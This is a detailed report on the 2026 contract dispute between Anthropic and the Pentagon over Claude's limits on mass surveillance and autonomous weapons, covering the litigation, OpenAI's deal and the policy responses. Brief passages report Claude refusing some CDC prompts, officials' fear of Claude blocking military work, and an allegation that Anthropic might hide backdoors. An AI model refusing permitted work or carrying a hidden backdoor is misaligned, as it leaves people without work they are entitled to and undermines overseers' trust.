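# Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude and its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon

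## How a contract disagreement became a public dispute

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) wanted a contract that let it use Claude, the AI company Anthropic's language model, for anything the law allows. Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In response, President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Anthropic sued. In August a federal court in California ruled for the company on one version of that finding, and in September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington,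 ruled two to one for the Pentagon on another. Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The petition was still open on 20 November, when Morse (2026) assessed its chances in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* The Pentagon has stopped using Claude, and by early December neither side had announced a new contract.

### Claude inside the Pentagon

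The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon. The judge ruled mostly for Anthropic, but based the account largely on facts that the government did not contest. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had access to Claude Gov, the versions that Anthropic built for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's business partners. According to Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, Claude ran on classified networks through Amazon's top-secret cloud and the software of Palantir, a data-analysis firm with extensive military contracts.

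The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 Claude received the highest cloud security authorisations for unclassified and controlled unclassified work. A month later the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In August the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches.

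Throughout, a usage policy governed the Pentagon's work with Claude. Such a policy is the part of a contract that sets out what a customer agrees not to do with a model. Anthropic had loosened the military version, under which the Pentagon could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But the policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". These two limits, which people on both sides came to call red lines, were already in place when the Pentagon signed the 2025 agreement.

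Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. The commercial Claude has three layers of protection: training that shapes how the model behaves, safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. On Claude Gov, the real-time safeguard only records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot intervene, and Anthropic sees neither the scores nor the prompts. If an analyst had given Claude the location records of an entire American city, Anthropic would have learned of it only if someone told the company.

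Because of its training, a model can decline a request without anyone at the company intervening. A senior administration official raised this worry in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), calling it unworkable to have Claude unexpectedly block a military application. Claude had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and the California court found nothing to suggest that anyone at the agency thought the refusals were malicious or even careless.

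### The talks over GenAI.mil

The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon was setting up GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI models, and discussed adding Claude. It told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and to accept a clause allowing the Pentagon, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Over the following months, the wording varied between "all lawful uses", "all lawful purposes" and "any lawful use", but each version meant that only the law, and not a supplier's policy, would limit what the military did with a model.

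Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits, which left a small gap on paper. Starting on 4 December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded emails and draft contract language for three months to try to close it. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for either use and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The Pentagon argued that a supplier should have no say over lawful operations. Amodei also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

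Hegseth made the clause general policy on 9 January 2026. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. The order came under a heading that included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". This presumably left Michael little room to compromise, since an exception for Anthropic would have contradicted the secretary's new written order.

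The argument was also becoming public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI inside democracies, and on 12 February he gave the New York Times an interview on the same subject. The press quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Michael and Amodei both complained about the "noise" in their emails.

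### The question about Venezuela

In early January, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. On 13 February, Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cited two sources who said the military had used Claude during the operation, not only in preparing for it. Claude's exact role is still unclear. Neither Axios nor the Wall Street Journal, whose reporting Straight Arrow News summarised in *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*, could confirm it.

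Officials were angry about a question that someone at Anthropic reportedly asked someone at Palantir after the raid. A senior administration official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether its software was involved, that this implied possible disapproval, and that the Pentagon would therefore re-evaluate the partnership. In that report, only the government threatened to end the partnership. Two days later, an official told Axios that one executive had asked another the question "in such a way to imply that they might disapprove", given that people had been shot.

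Anthropic denied it. A spokesperson said that the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, nor with any partner "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". Someone could still have asked a question in a technical conversation, so the two accounts may be closer than they sound. They differ on the tone of the question, and there is little evidence about that. According to Semafor, a senior Palantir executive took the question as disapproval, was alarmed and told the Pentagon. Michael described the incident in a court declaration in March but did not name the Anthropic executive. The California court could not tell from the government's file whether the person had doubted Claude's fitness for the task, the morality of the raid, or something else, and noted that Michael pointed to no attempt to stop Claude's use. The government also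 did not dispute that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the break, that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

The episode also drew attention to the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic. Michael said on the All-In podcast in March that this dependence had come as a shock and had led to the break, Fortune (2026) reported. At the time, Claude was the only AI model in use on the military's classified systems. If a supplier might object to an operation afterward, officials could reasonably ask what it might do during one, even though Anthropic had no way to shut the model off.

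A second disputed conversation added to the same fear. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported an official's claim about a discussion of missile defence, where decisions may have to be made within minutes or seconds. According to the official, Amodei said that the Pentagon could call Anthropic and the two would work it out. An Anthropic spokesperson called this "patently false" and said the company had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. Michael later gave a similar account under oath, declaring that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would need to call in real time for an exception to one of the limits. By his account, Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but a military planner could just as easily have taken this to mean that the company could refuse a request in the middle of an operation.

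### A deadline and two threats

Amodei went to the Pentagon on 24 February with Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. Hegseth brought his deputy, two under secretaries (including Michael), his chief spokesman and the Pentagon's top lawyer. Axios's *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) cites one source who said the meeting stayed cordial and a senior defence official who called it "not warm and fuzzy at all". By Heck's account, which the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but added that he had other suppliers who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He also brought up the question put to Palantir, and Amodei denied that Anthropic had voiced any concern.

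Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency, or it might invoke the Defense Production Act. That law lets the president compel companies to accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence, and the government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to get more vaccines and ventilators. A senior defence official told Axios that the aim of using it against Anthropic would be to make the company adapt Claude to the Pentagon's needs without any safeguards.

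The two threats seem inconsistent, since the first implied that Claude was a hazard to be removed and the second that the military could not do without it. The need was real. Before the meeting, a defence official had told Axios, "The only reason we're still talking to these people is we need them." An official who saw that dependence as the danger could have meant both threats.

Amodei refused on 26 February. In a public statement, he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it was asking for.

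### The posts of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. that Friday, before the deadline, Trump wrote on Truth Social, his social media platform, that Anthropic was a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" trying to dictate how the military fights. He directed every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that time.

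A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "arrogance and betrayal" and of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk and that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertising. Anthropic disputed his authority to bar contractors in this way and said it would challenge any designation in court.

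Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) cited one unnamed source who said Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal just as Hegseth posted. The source said the deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of data on Americans, including their locations, their web browsing and financial records bought from data brokers. If that is right, the two sides were still far apart on surveillance on the last afternoon.

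OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Civilian agencies, including the General Services Administration and the Office of Personnel Management, began cutting off Claude the same day. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed early the next week.

### "Very close"

The Pentagon completed the formal paperwork after the posts. On 2 March, Michael finished a four-page memorandum in which he called Anthropic "an unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received his letter the next day. In the letter, he relied on Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252), a procurement statute. Its legal effect was to exclude Anthropic from supplying national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor, which was narrower than what his post had described. The Pentagon also designated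 the company under a second statute, Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. § 4713), so two courts came to review the matter.

That same morning, 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft. He thanked Amodei for being fast, wrote "I think we are very close here," and added that he was running out of time. The California court found this hard to reconcile with the memorandum he had finished two days before. The two may be partly consistent, because Michael had traced part of the risk to the contract terms Anthropic insisted on, and a signed agreement would have removed that part. It would not have addressed the rest of the memorandum, where he described Anthropic as a "hostile party" that might hide backdoors in its model.

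The two sides did not reach an agreement. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Trump told Politico on 5 March that he had "fired" Anthropic "like dogs", while Amodei said his priority was to keep the military from losing important tools "in the middle of major combat operations". The United States was by then at war with Iran. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, and extended the ban to defence contractors' work for the Pentagon. The California court dates the order to 5 March, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion, gives 6 March.

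### Taking Claude out

The 180 days ran to the start of September. A preliminary ruling in California in late March blocked the Section 3252 designation, but the Section 4713 designation stayed in force and the removal continued. Meanwhile, other parts of the government were moving closer to Anthropic. In April, Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos, a new model it was deploying for defensive cybersecurity, and the press soon reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use it. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signalled that relations were improving, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Back in Trump’s Favour, Says US Commerce Chief* (2026). But *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's position had not changed.

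On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The work on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence, had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reports his view that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of Anthropic. Michael said that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. But an anonymous official said they got as much done in 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription as in four hours on government systems. The official attributed this more to features missing from GenAI.mil, such as the ability to build agents, than to its models.

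The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) relayed the report in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* and wrote that Claude was not removed by the end-of-August deadline because it was built into too many systems.

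## The case for two limits and the case for any lawful use

The Pentagon gave up Claude over two uses it said it did not want. The day before the deadline, its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). But it still insisted on "all lawful purposes". Much of the argument was therefore about who could prohibit a use, and whether the law already prohibited enough.

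### What Anthropic would and would not allow

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defined fully autonomous weapons as those that choose and attack targets with humans "out of the loop entirely". He did not define mass domestic surveillance, but he gave the example of the government buying records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, and using AI to combine them.

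The two limits still allowed the military to use Claude for many purposes. Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work, and he listed operational planning and cyber operations among the Pentagon's existing uses of Claude. He called partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy".

The reasoning goes back to Amodei's January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* quotes its central rule, that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". Amodei drew an absolute line against domestic mass surveillance, but The Decoder reports that he found autonomous weapons more complicated. His main worry about them was that too few people would have "fingers on the button",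 so a small group could command force that now requires the cooperation of many.

### Why the law might not be enough on surveillance

Amodei's first premise is that American law has a gap. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, and the government often needs a warrant to get private records, but agencies do not think they need one for data they buy. According to The Spokesman-Review, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence found in a 2022 report that agencies treated purchased data as "publicly available information". The office also warned that such data could reveal "sensitive and intimate information" about people.

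The data often comes from ordinary phone apps. Someone shares their location with a weather app, and a company called a data broker ends up selling it. Government agencies have bought and used this data without needing a language model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* (2026) lists the tax service, the Border Patrol and the FBI among the agencies that have bought location data without a warrant. It also describes a California county that used such data to count people at church services. The data was precise enough to show which buildings on the property each person had entered.

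The second premise is that AI changes what can be done with such data. An analyst can work out a good deal about one person from a trail of locations, but no agency has enough analysts to do this for everyone. Amodei argued that AI removes that obstacle and can assemble a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale". *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that a model could read every message in a large database and give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. A keyword search could not do this, because a dissident can avoid the keywords. The essay describes such scoring as currently lawful.

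From these two premises Amodei concluded that the law permits surveillance that lawmakers never had to consider. In an email quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he wrote that AI changes surveillance of Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He also had a more practical worry, that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. A promise to obey the law would not solve the first problem, because the law itself allows the surveillance. He told Michael this directly, saying that US law does permit domestic surveillance, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026).

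The conclusion is easier to attack than the premises, since the intelligence agencies themselves acknowledge buying the data. The House passed a bill to close the gap in 2024 and the Senate never voted on it, which could mean that the law is out of date or that elected legislators have declined to change it. Even if the law is out of date, a supplier is not obviously entitled to fill the gap. Amodei seems to have seen some merit in this objection. In an interview on 28 February, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, he argued that Congress needed to set the rules.

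The limit on mass surveillance was also loosely worded. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, supported Anthropic's lawsuit but pointed out that "mass surveillance" is not a term in American surveillance law. Cameras outside the Pentagon that match every visitor's face against images of known terrorists are mass surveillance, and they are legal. He advised Anthropic to ban only the covert acquisition of bulk data and to let Claude analyse whatever the government had lawfully acquired. That rule would be clearer, but it would permit Amodei's main example of what the limit should prevent, in which the government buys the data and Claude analyses it.

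### Two objections to autonomous weapons

Amodei's better-known objection to fully autonomous weapons is that today's models are not reliable enough and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He accepted that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but said it had not taken up the offer. This objection could stop applying as models become more reliable, and they have improved a good deal since he made it in February.

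The evidence on this point is indirect. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a nuclear war game at King's College London in which many leading models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, quickly favoured launching warheads. That is alarming, but the game tested judgement in a simulated crisis and did not measure how often a model would mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier. The government's own court file may help Amodei more. Michael wrote there that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation", and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If both claims are right, there is reason to hesitate before letting any of these models choose targets alone.

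The other objection is about oversight. Soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, and Amodei doubted that a weapon without proper oversight could exercise the judgement that trained troops do. In June he warned in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders and help a government entrench its power. He suggested giving a court or legal review panel an off switch and banning fully autonomous weapons at home, though he accepted that there was a legitimate case for using them against foreign enemies. Better models would not resolve this objection, because a perfectly reliable drone army would be more useful to someone giving unlawful orders.

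### Why the Pentagon wanted no supplier's limits

Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that voters choose the president, who appoints the defence secretary, and Congress can question both, while nobody elected Amodei. He was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but said it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He also argued that a supplier that can withhold or set conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk, even if it intends no sabotage.

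The principle does not depend on one's opinion of Anthropic's particular limits. Another supplier might forbid the use of its model to defend a certain ally, and many people who admire Amodei's stand would then want elected officials to prevail. Amodei could reply that a company can decline to help with something without forbidding it, since the Pentagon can use another tool. The Pentagon had also agreed to the two limits in 2025, and Amodei acknowledged its right to choose other contractors. But Claude was one of very few models available for classified work at the time. Although xAI had signed a deal to supply another, the Pentagon needed until the autumn to move its work off Claude.

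The Pentagon also held that existing rules were enough. It considered mass surveillance of Americans already illegal, and Michael told reporters that the country had "a robust set of laws about surveillance", Breaking Defense reported. He added that the Pentagon had regulated autonomy for years. On this view, Anthropic's limits are unnecessary if they repeat the law, and if they go beyond it, as Amodei openly wanted, a company is substituting its judgement for that of Congress.

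Michael argued that relying on exceptions was impractical. According to Pirate Wires, he described putting scenarios to Anthropic. In one, hundreds of drones descend at night on a sleeping base, and only an AI-guided laser can stop them. In another, hypersonic missiles leave 90 seconds to act. By his account, Anthropic offered an exception each time, which only frustrated him more. SecurityWeek quotes him as saying "I can't predict for the next 20 years" what the military might use AI for. He also rejected any distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, and in an email called Anthropic's guardrails "just not workable".

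His most serious charge was that Anthropic expected the Pentagon to phone for permission. He wrote in his March memorandum that the company had sought "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and later said this referred to the remark he attributed to its leaders at the 4 December meeting. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond the usage policy. Anthropic's spokesman told Semafor that every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defence.

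Michael's own account of the scenarios, in which Anthropic kept granting exceptions during the talks, fits that denial fairly well. Perhaps both sides remember part of the conversation correctly. Anthropic may have agreed to the cases Michael raised and suggested a call for unforeseen ones, though a commander with 90 seconds would not have time to call.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce a veto, but a contract term might still delay an operation if a lawyer at the Pentagon or Palantir was unsure whether the plan breached it. Wittes's complaint about loose wording supports the Pentagon's case here, because vague terms are easier to dispute in the middle of an operation. The rival suppliers had already accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work, so officials could avoid the problem by buying from them.

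The two sides tried to agree on wording. According to PPC Land, Amodei said the Pentagon sent language that appeared to accept his terms but included exceptions such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate". He saw no real concession in that. It is hard to see what wording could have satisfied both sides, since Anthropic wanted limits that the Pentagon could not waive by itself, and the Pentagon objected to such limits.

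### Location records for a whole city

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence office buys a year of phone-location records for everyone in an American city. To catch foreign spies, it asks Claude to find people who regularly go near the homes of soldiers from a local base. Anthropic's limit would rule this out because Claude would be analysing the lives of a great many people whom nobody suspects of anything.

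Under "any lawful use", Claude could probably do the analysis. The office could buy the records without a warrant. It would have to follow the executive branch's rules on intelligence about Americans, which impose real restrictions but were not written with this kind of analysis in mind.

If the office already suspected one man and asked Claude to trace only his phone, Anthropic would presumably have allowed it, because it supported counterintelligence. But Claude might have to search through everyone's records to find his, and the public wording of the limit doesn't make clear whether it covers this case.

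The final talks centred on bulk data of this kind, according to a New York Times report cited by Scott, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center. The newspaper also reported that Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

The line is probably drawn there because of oversight, even though such material can include Americans' private messages. Congress wrote rules for Section 702 of the act, and a special court approves its use. The trade in commercial data falls outside that system, the Foundation for American Innovation notes. Section 702 lets the government target foreigners abroad, but it also picks up the messages of Americans who communicate with them. Goitein (2026) told Congress that the government had made more than 13,000 known searches of Section 702 data for information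 about Americans in 2024.

Parnell's denial could still have been sincere if he took "mass surveillance" to mean illegal spying, which would not include analysing records bought on the open market. Just Security proposed that Congress ask the government when it believes it may conduct mass surveillance of Americans, and on what authority. Until officials answer, outsiders cannot tell how much "all lawful uses" would allow.

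### A drone that loses its link

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and has since revised. It requires the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is weaker than requiring a person to approve each strike. A commander might exercise judgment before launch by deciding that a drone may attack any tank in a certain valley for the next hour.

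The directive also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and ships, so the Pentagon's own policy makes a distinction similar to the defensive one that Michael rejected. The Pentagon can change the directive without Congress because it is a policy, not a statute. The Pentagon has a stricter rule for nuclear weapons. A senior defence official told the Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that a human remains in the loop on all decisions to use them.

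Enemy jamming might cut the link between a tank-hunting drone and its operator. If the operator has already chosen a tank and the drone goes on to hit it, Anthropic's limit would probably allow the attack because a person selected the target. If the drone instead finds another tank and fires on it, the weapon fits Amodei's definition of full autonomy. "Any lawful use" could permit the second attack if the Pentagon had approved the weapon for such use and the attack complied with the law of war.

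The military argument is strongest here, because a drone that must wait for approval is useless if the enemy can jam its link. But jamming also prevents anyone from calling the drone off if it has mistakenly targeted a bus, so reliability matters most in these conditions.

Wittes suspected that this part of the dispute was largely hypothetical, because the military was not using fully autonomous weapons at the time. If he is right, accepting the limit would have restricted the Pentagon little in the short run, but it would also have protected few people. Claude is probably too large to run on a small drone, and would more likely help direct many drones from elsewhere.

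### The school in Minab

On 28 February, a missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed an estimated 120 children. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Amodei told Bloomberg in June he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, which he called "a really terrible thing to happen". He also said that such a use would not have violated Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision.

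His answer shows how narrow the weapons limit was. Claude could have proposed a target and recommended striking it, as long as an officer approved. The limit did not depend on whether the target was correct or how many people died.

The Next Web also reports that the Pentagon struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of an AI platform that runs Claude, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average does not prove that anyone rushed, because many officers can work at once and planners may have chosen many of the targets well beforehand. But Amodei defines full autonomy without specifying how long the human must spend on a decision or how much they must know, so an officer who approves a model's suggestion after a few seconds still counts as being in the loop.

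## How OpenAI, other companies and Congress responded

OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but said that contract wording, references to existing law and technical controls would still keep its models out of mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. People still dispute whether its contract contains the limits Anthropic wanted. The answer depends on a few clauses, some of which OpenAI changed within days.

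### OpenAI's agreement

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo before the deadline that the company shared Anthropic's red lines. After the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon, he announced a deal for classified work, and the next day OpenAI published extracts from it in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). OpenAI also listed a third red line, against "high-stakes automated decisions" such as social credit scoring. It said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic. It also said it opposed the supply chain risk designation.

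Under the weapons clause, the Pentagon may not use OpenAI's models to "independently direct autonomous weapons" "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department's policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can exercise before launch. If the weapon then chooses its own targets and the policy doesn't require human control, the clause doesn't seem to forbid using OpenAI's models to direct it. OpenAI's stated red line is broader than the clause it published, because it rules out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons.

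The original surveillance clause prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" and cited the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and other existing rules. The clause left open the gap over purchased data that worried Amodei.

On 2 March, OpenAI announced an amendment that closed much of that gap. The new wording bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon agreed that this ruled out deliberate tracking or monitoring, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". It also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

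The amended clause's wording is broader than Anthropic's limit in one way, because it omits the word "mass" and so could cover the tracking of a single American. It seems to prohibit searching a whole city's phone-location records, unless the Pentagon argued that hunting for foreign spies is not domestic surveillance. But the word "intentionally" excludes accidental collection, which Amodei also feared. The clause also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer might read as prohibiting only what the law already prohibits. That reading is a little strained, because the mention of bought data would then have almost no effect.

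Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, defended the Pentagon, saying OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected", according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. He was describing the deal as first announced, so his remark does not show that Anthropic was offered the amended surveillance clause. Axios's source said the last offer to Anthropic would have required it to allow analysis of bought data about Americans. If that is right, the Pentagon gave OpenAI within three days something it had refused Anthropic. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal.

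### Who decides, and what the company can see

Under OpenAI's contract, the Pentagon first decides whether a use is lawful. OpenAI can disagree, and it says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. Anthropic wanted two prohibitions that would apply even to lawful uses and that the Pentagon could not waive by itself. The two arrangements would differ less in daily use, because Anthropic would also have relied on Pentagon staff to apply its limits.

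The contracts would differ more if the law changed. Anthropic's limits did not depend on any statute, so a new law permitting mass surveillance would not have affected them. OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes could not loosen its terms. The published wording supports this only in part. The testing requirements cite the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, but the wording gives no date for the "Department policy" that sets when a weapon needs human control. Other parts of the contract may settle this.

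OpenAI has a stronger case than Anthropic on technical control. It runs its models in the cloud with its own safeguards, including programs called classifiers that detect prohibited requests. Its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the government. OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Anthropic had no comparable way to monitor how the Pentagon used Claude Gov.

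OpenAI also argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because such weapons need a model on the device, and its contract covers only the cloud. This argument holds for a drone that has lost its connection, but it is less convincing for a model in a data centre that assigns targets to many connected drones. Protection in that case would have to come from OpenAI's safeguards and staff, or from the conditional clause.

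### "Safety theater"

Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Amodei wrote an internal post that called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". The post leaked on 4 March. He also called OpenAI's staff "gullible", according to *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026), and criticised the Trump administration.

OpenAI had already made the opposite case on its own page, writing that other laboratories had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" and relied mainly on usage policies, while OpenAI had kept control of its own safeguards. This is a fair point about Claude Gov, but it does not answer the complaint about the contract's wording. An Anthropic spokesperson had put that complaint more carefully before the deadline, telling Fortune that the Pentagon's latest offer came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at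 will" (*Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex*, 2026). The objection still has some force against OpenAI's weapons clause, but less against the amended surveillance clause, which did not exist when Amodei wrote his post.

On 5 March, Amodei apologised for the post's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026). He said the post did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and was already out of date. He did not say which of its criticisms he had dropped, and he repeated that Anthropic's two exceptions were its only concerns. He offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost, with engineering support, for as long as the transition required and the government allowed.

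### The companies that replaced Claude

By the time of the break, Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to supply its Grok model for classified systems. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with a larger group. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then included xAI, with Oracle added a few hours later. The agreements covered Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's labels for networks that carry secret and more sensitive information.

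DW reported that the Pentagon described the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use", and Reuters reported that Google's agreement allowed "any lawful government purpose". These phrases are close to what Anthropic refused, but they do not show whether the companies negotiated other restrictions, as OpenAI had. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained in her office's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails".

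Some of the eight companies mainly provide chips or cloud computing, so the list does not show whose models took over Claude's work. In September, Michael mentioned ChatGPT and Grok when discussing the Maven intelligence system. It is unclear how the Pentagon divided the rest of the work. Reflection, a start-up, develops open models, which customers can run on their own computers. Reflection has no technical way to switch off a customer's copy, so its models avoid much of the risk that Michael said he saw in Claude.

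### Rivals' employees, retired officers and a senator

Some Google and OpenAI employees signed open letters urging their employers to keep the same two limits as Anthropic, and a smaller group later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, even though their employers stood to gain from its exclusion. The employees spoke for themselves, and Google still signed its agreement for classified networks in the spring.

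Former service secretaries and retired officers also filed a brief against the designation. Their support makes it harder to describe the dispute as the military against Silicon Valley, although they had not taken part in the negotiations and did not have to plan operations around Claude. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, questioned whether politics rather than careful analysis had driven the decision. The America First Policy Institute and others defended the Pentagon, arguing that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI.

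### New rules from the White House

Trump made much of the Pentagon's position into government-wide policy on 5 June. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he ordered national security agencies to ensure that no company could "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that the military depends on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but they can grant exceptions of up to a year. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, many saw the termination rule as a response to the fight with Anthropic.

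This makes military sense, because a commander who relies on a model in combat needs to know that it will still work the next day, whatever its maker thinks of the war. Trump also told agencies to bring in models from several suppliers, which would reduce the dependence that had alarmed Michael.

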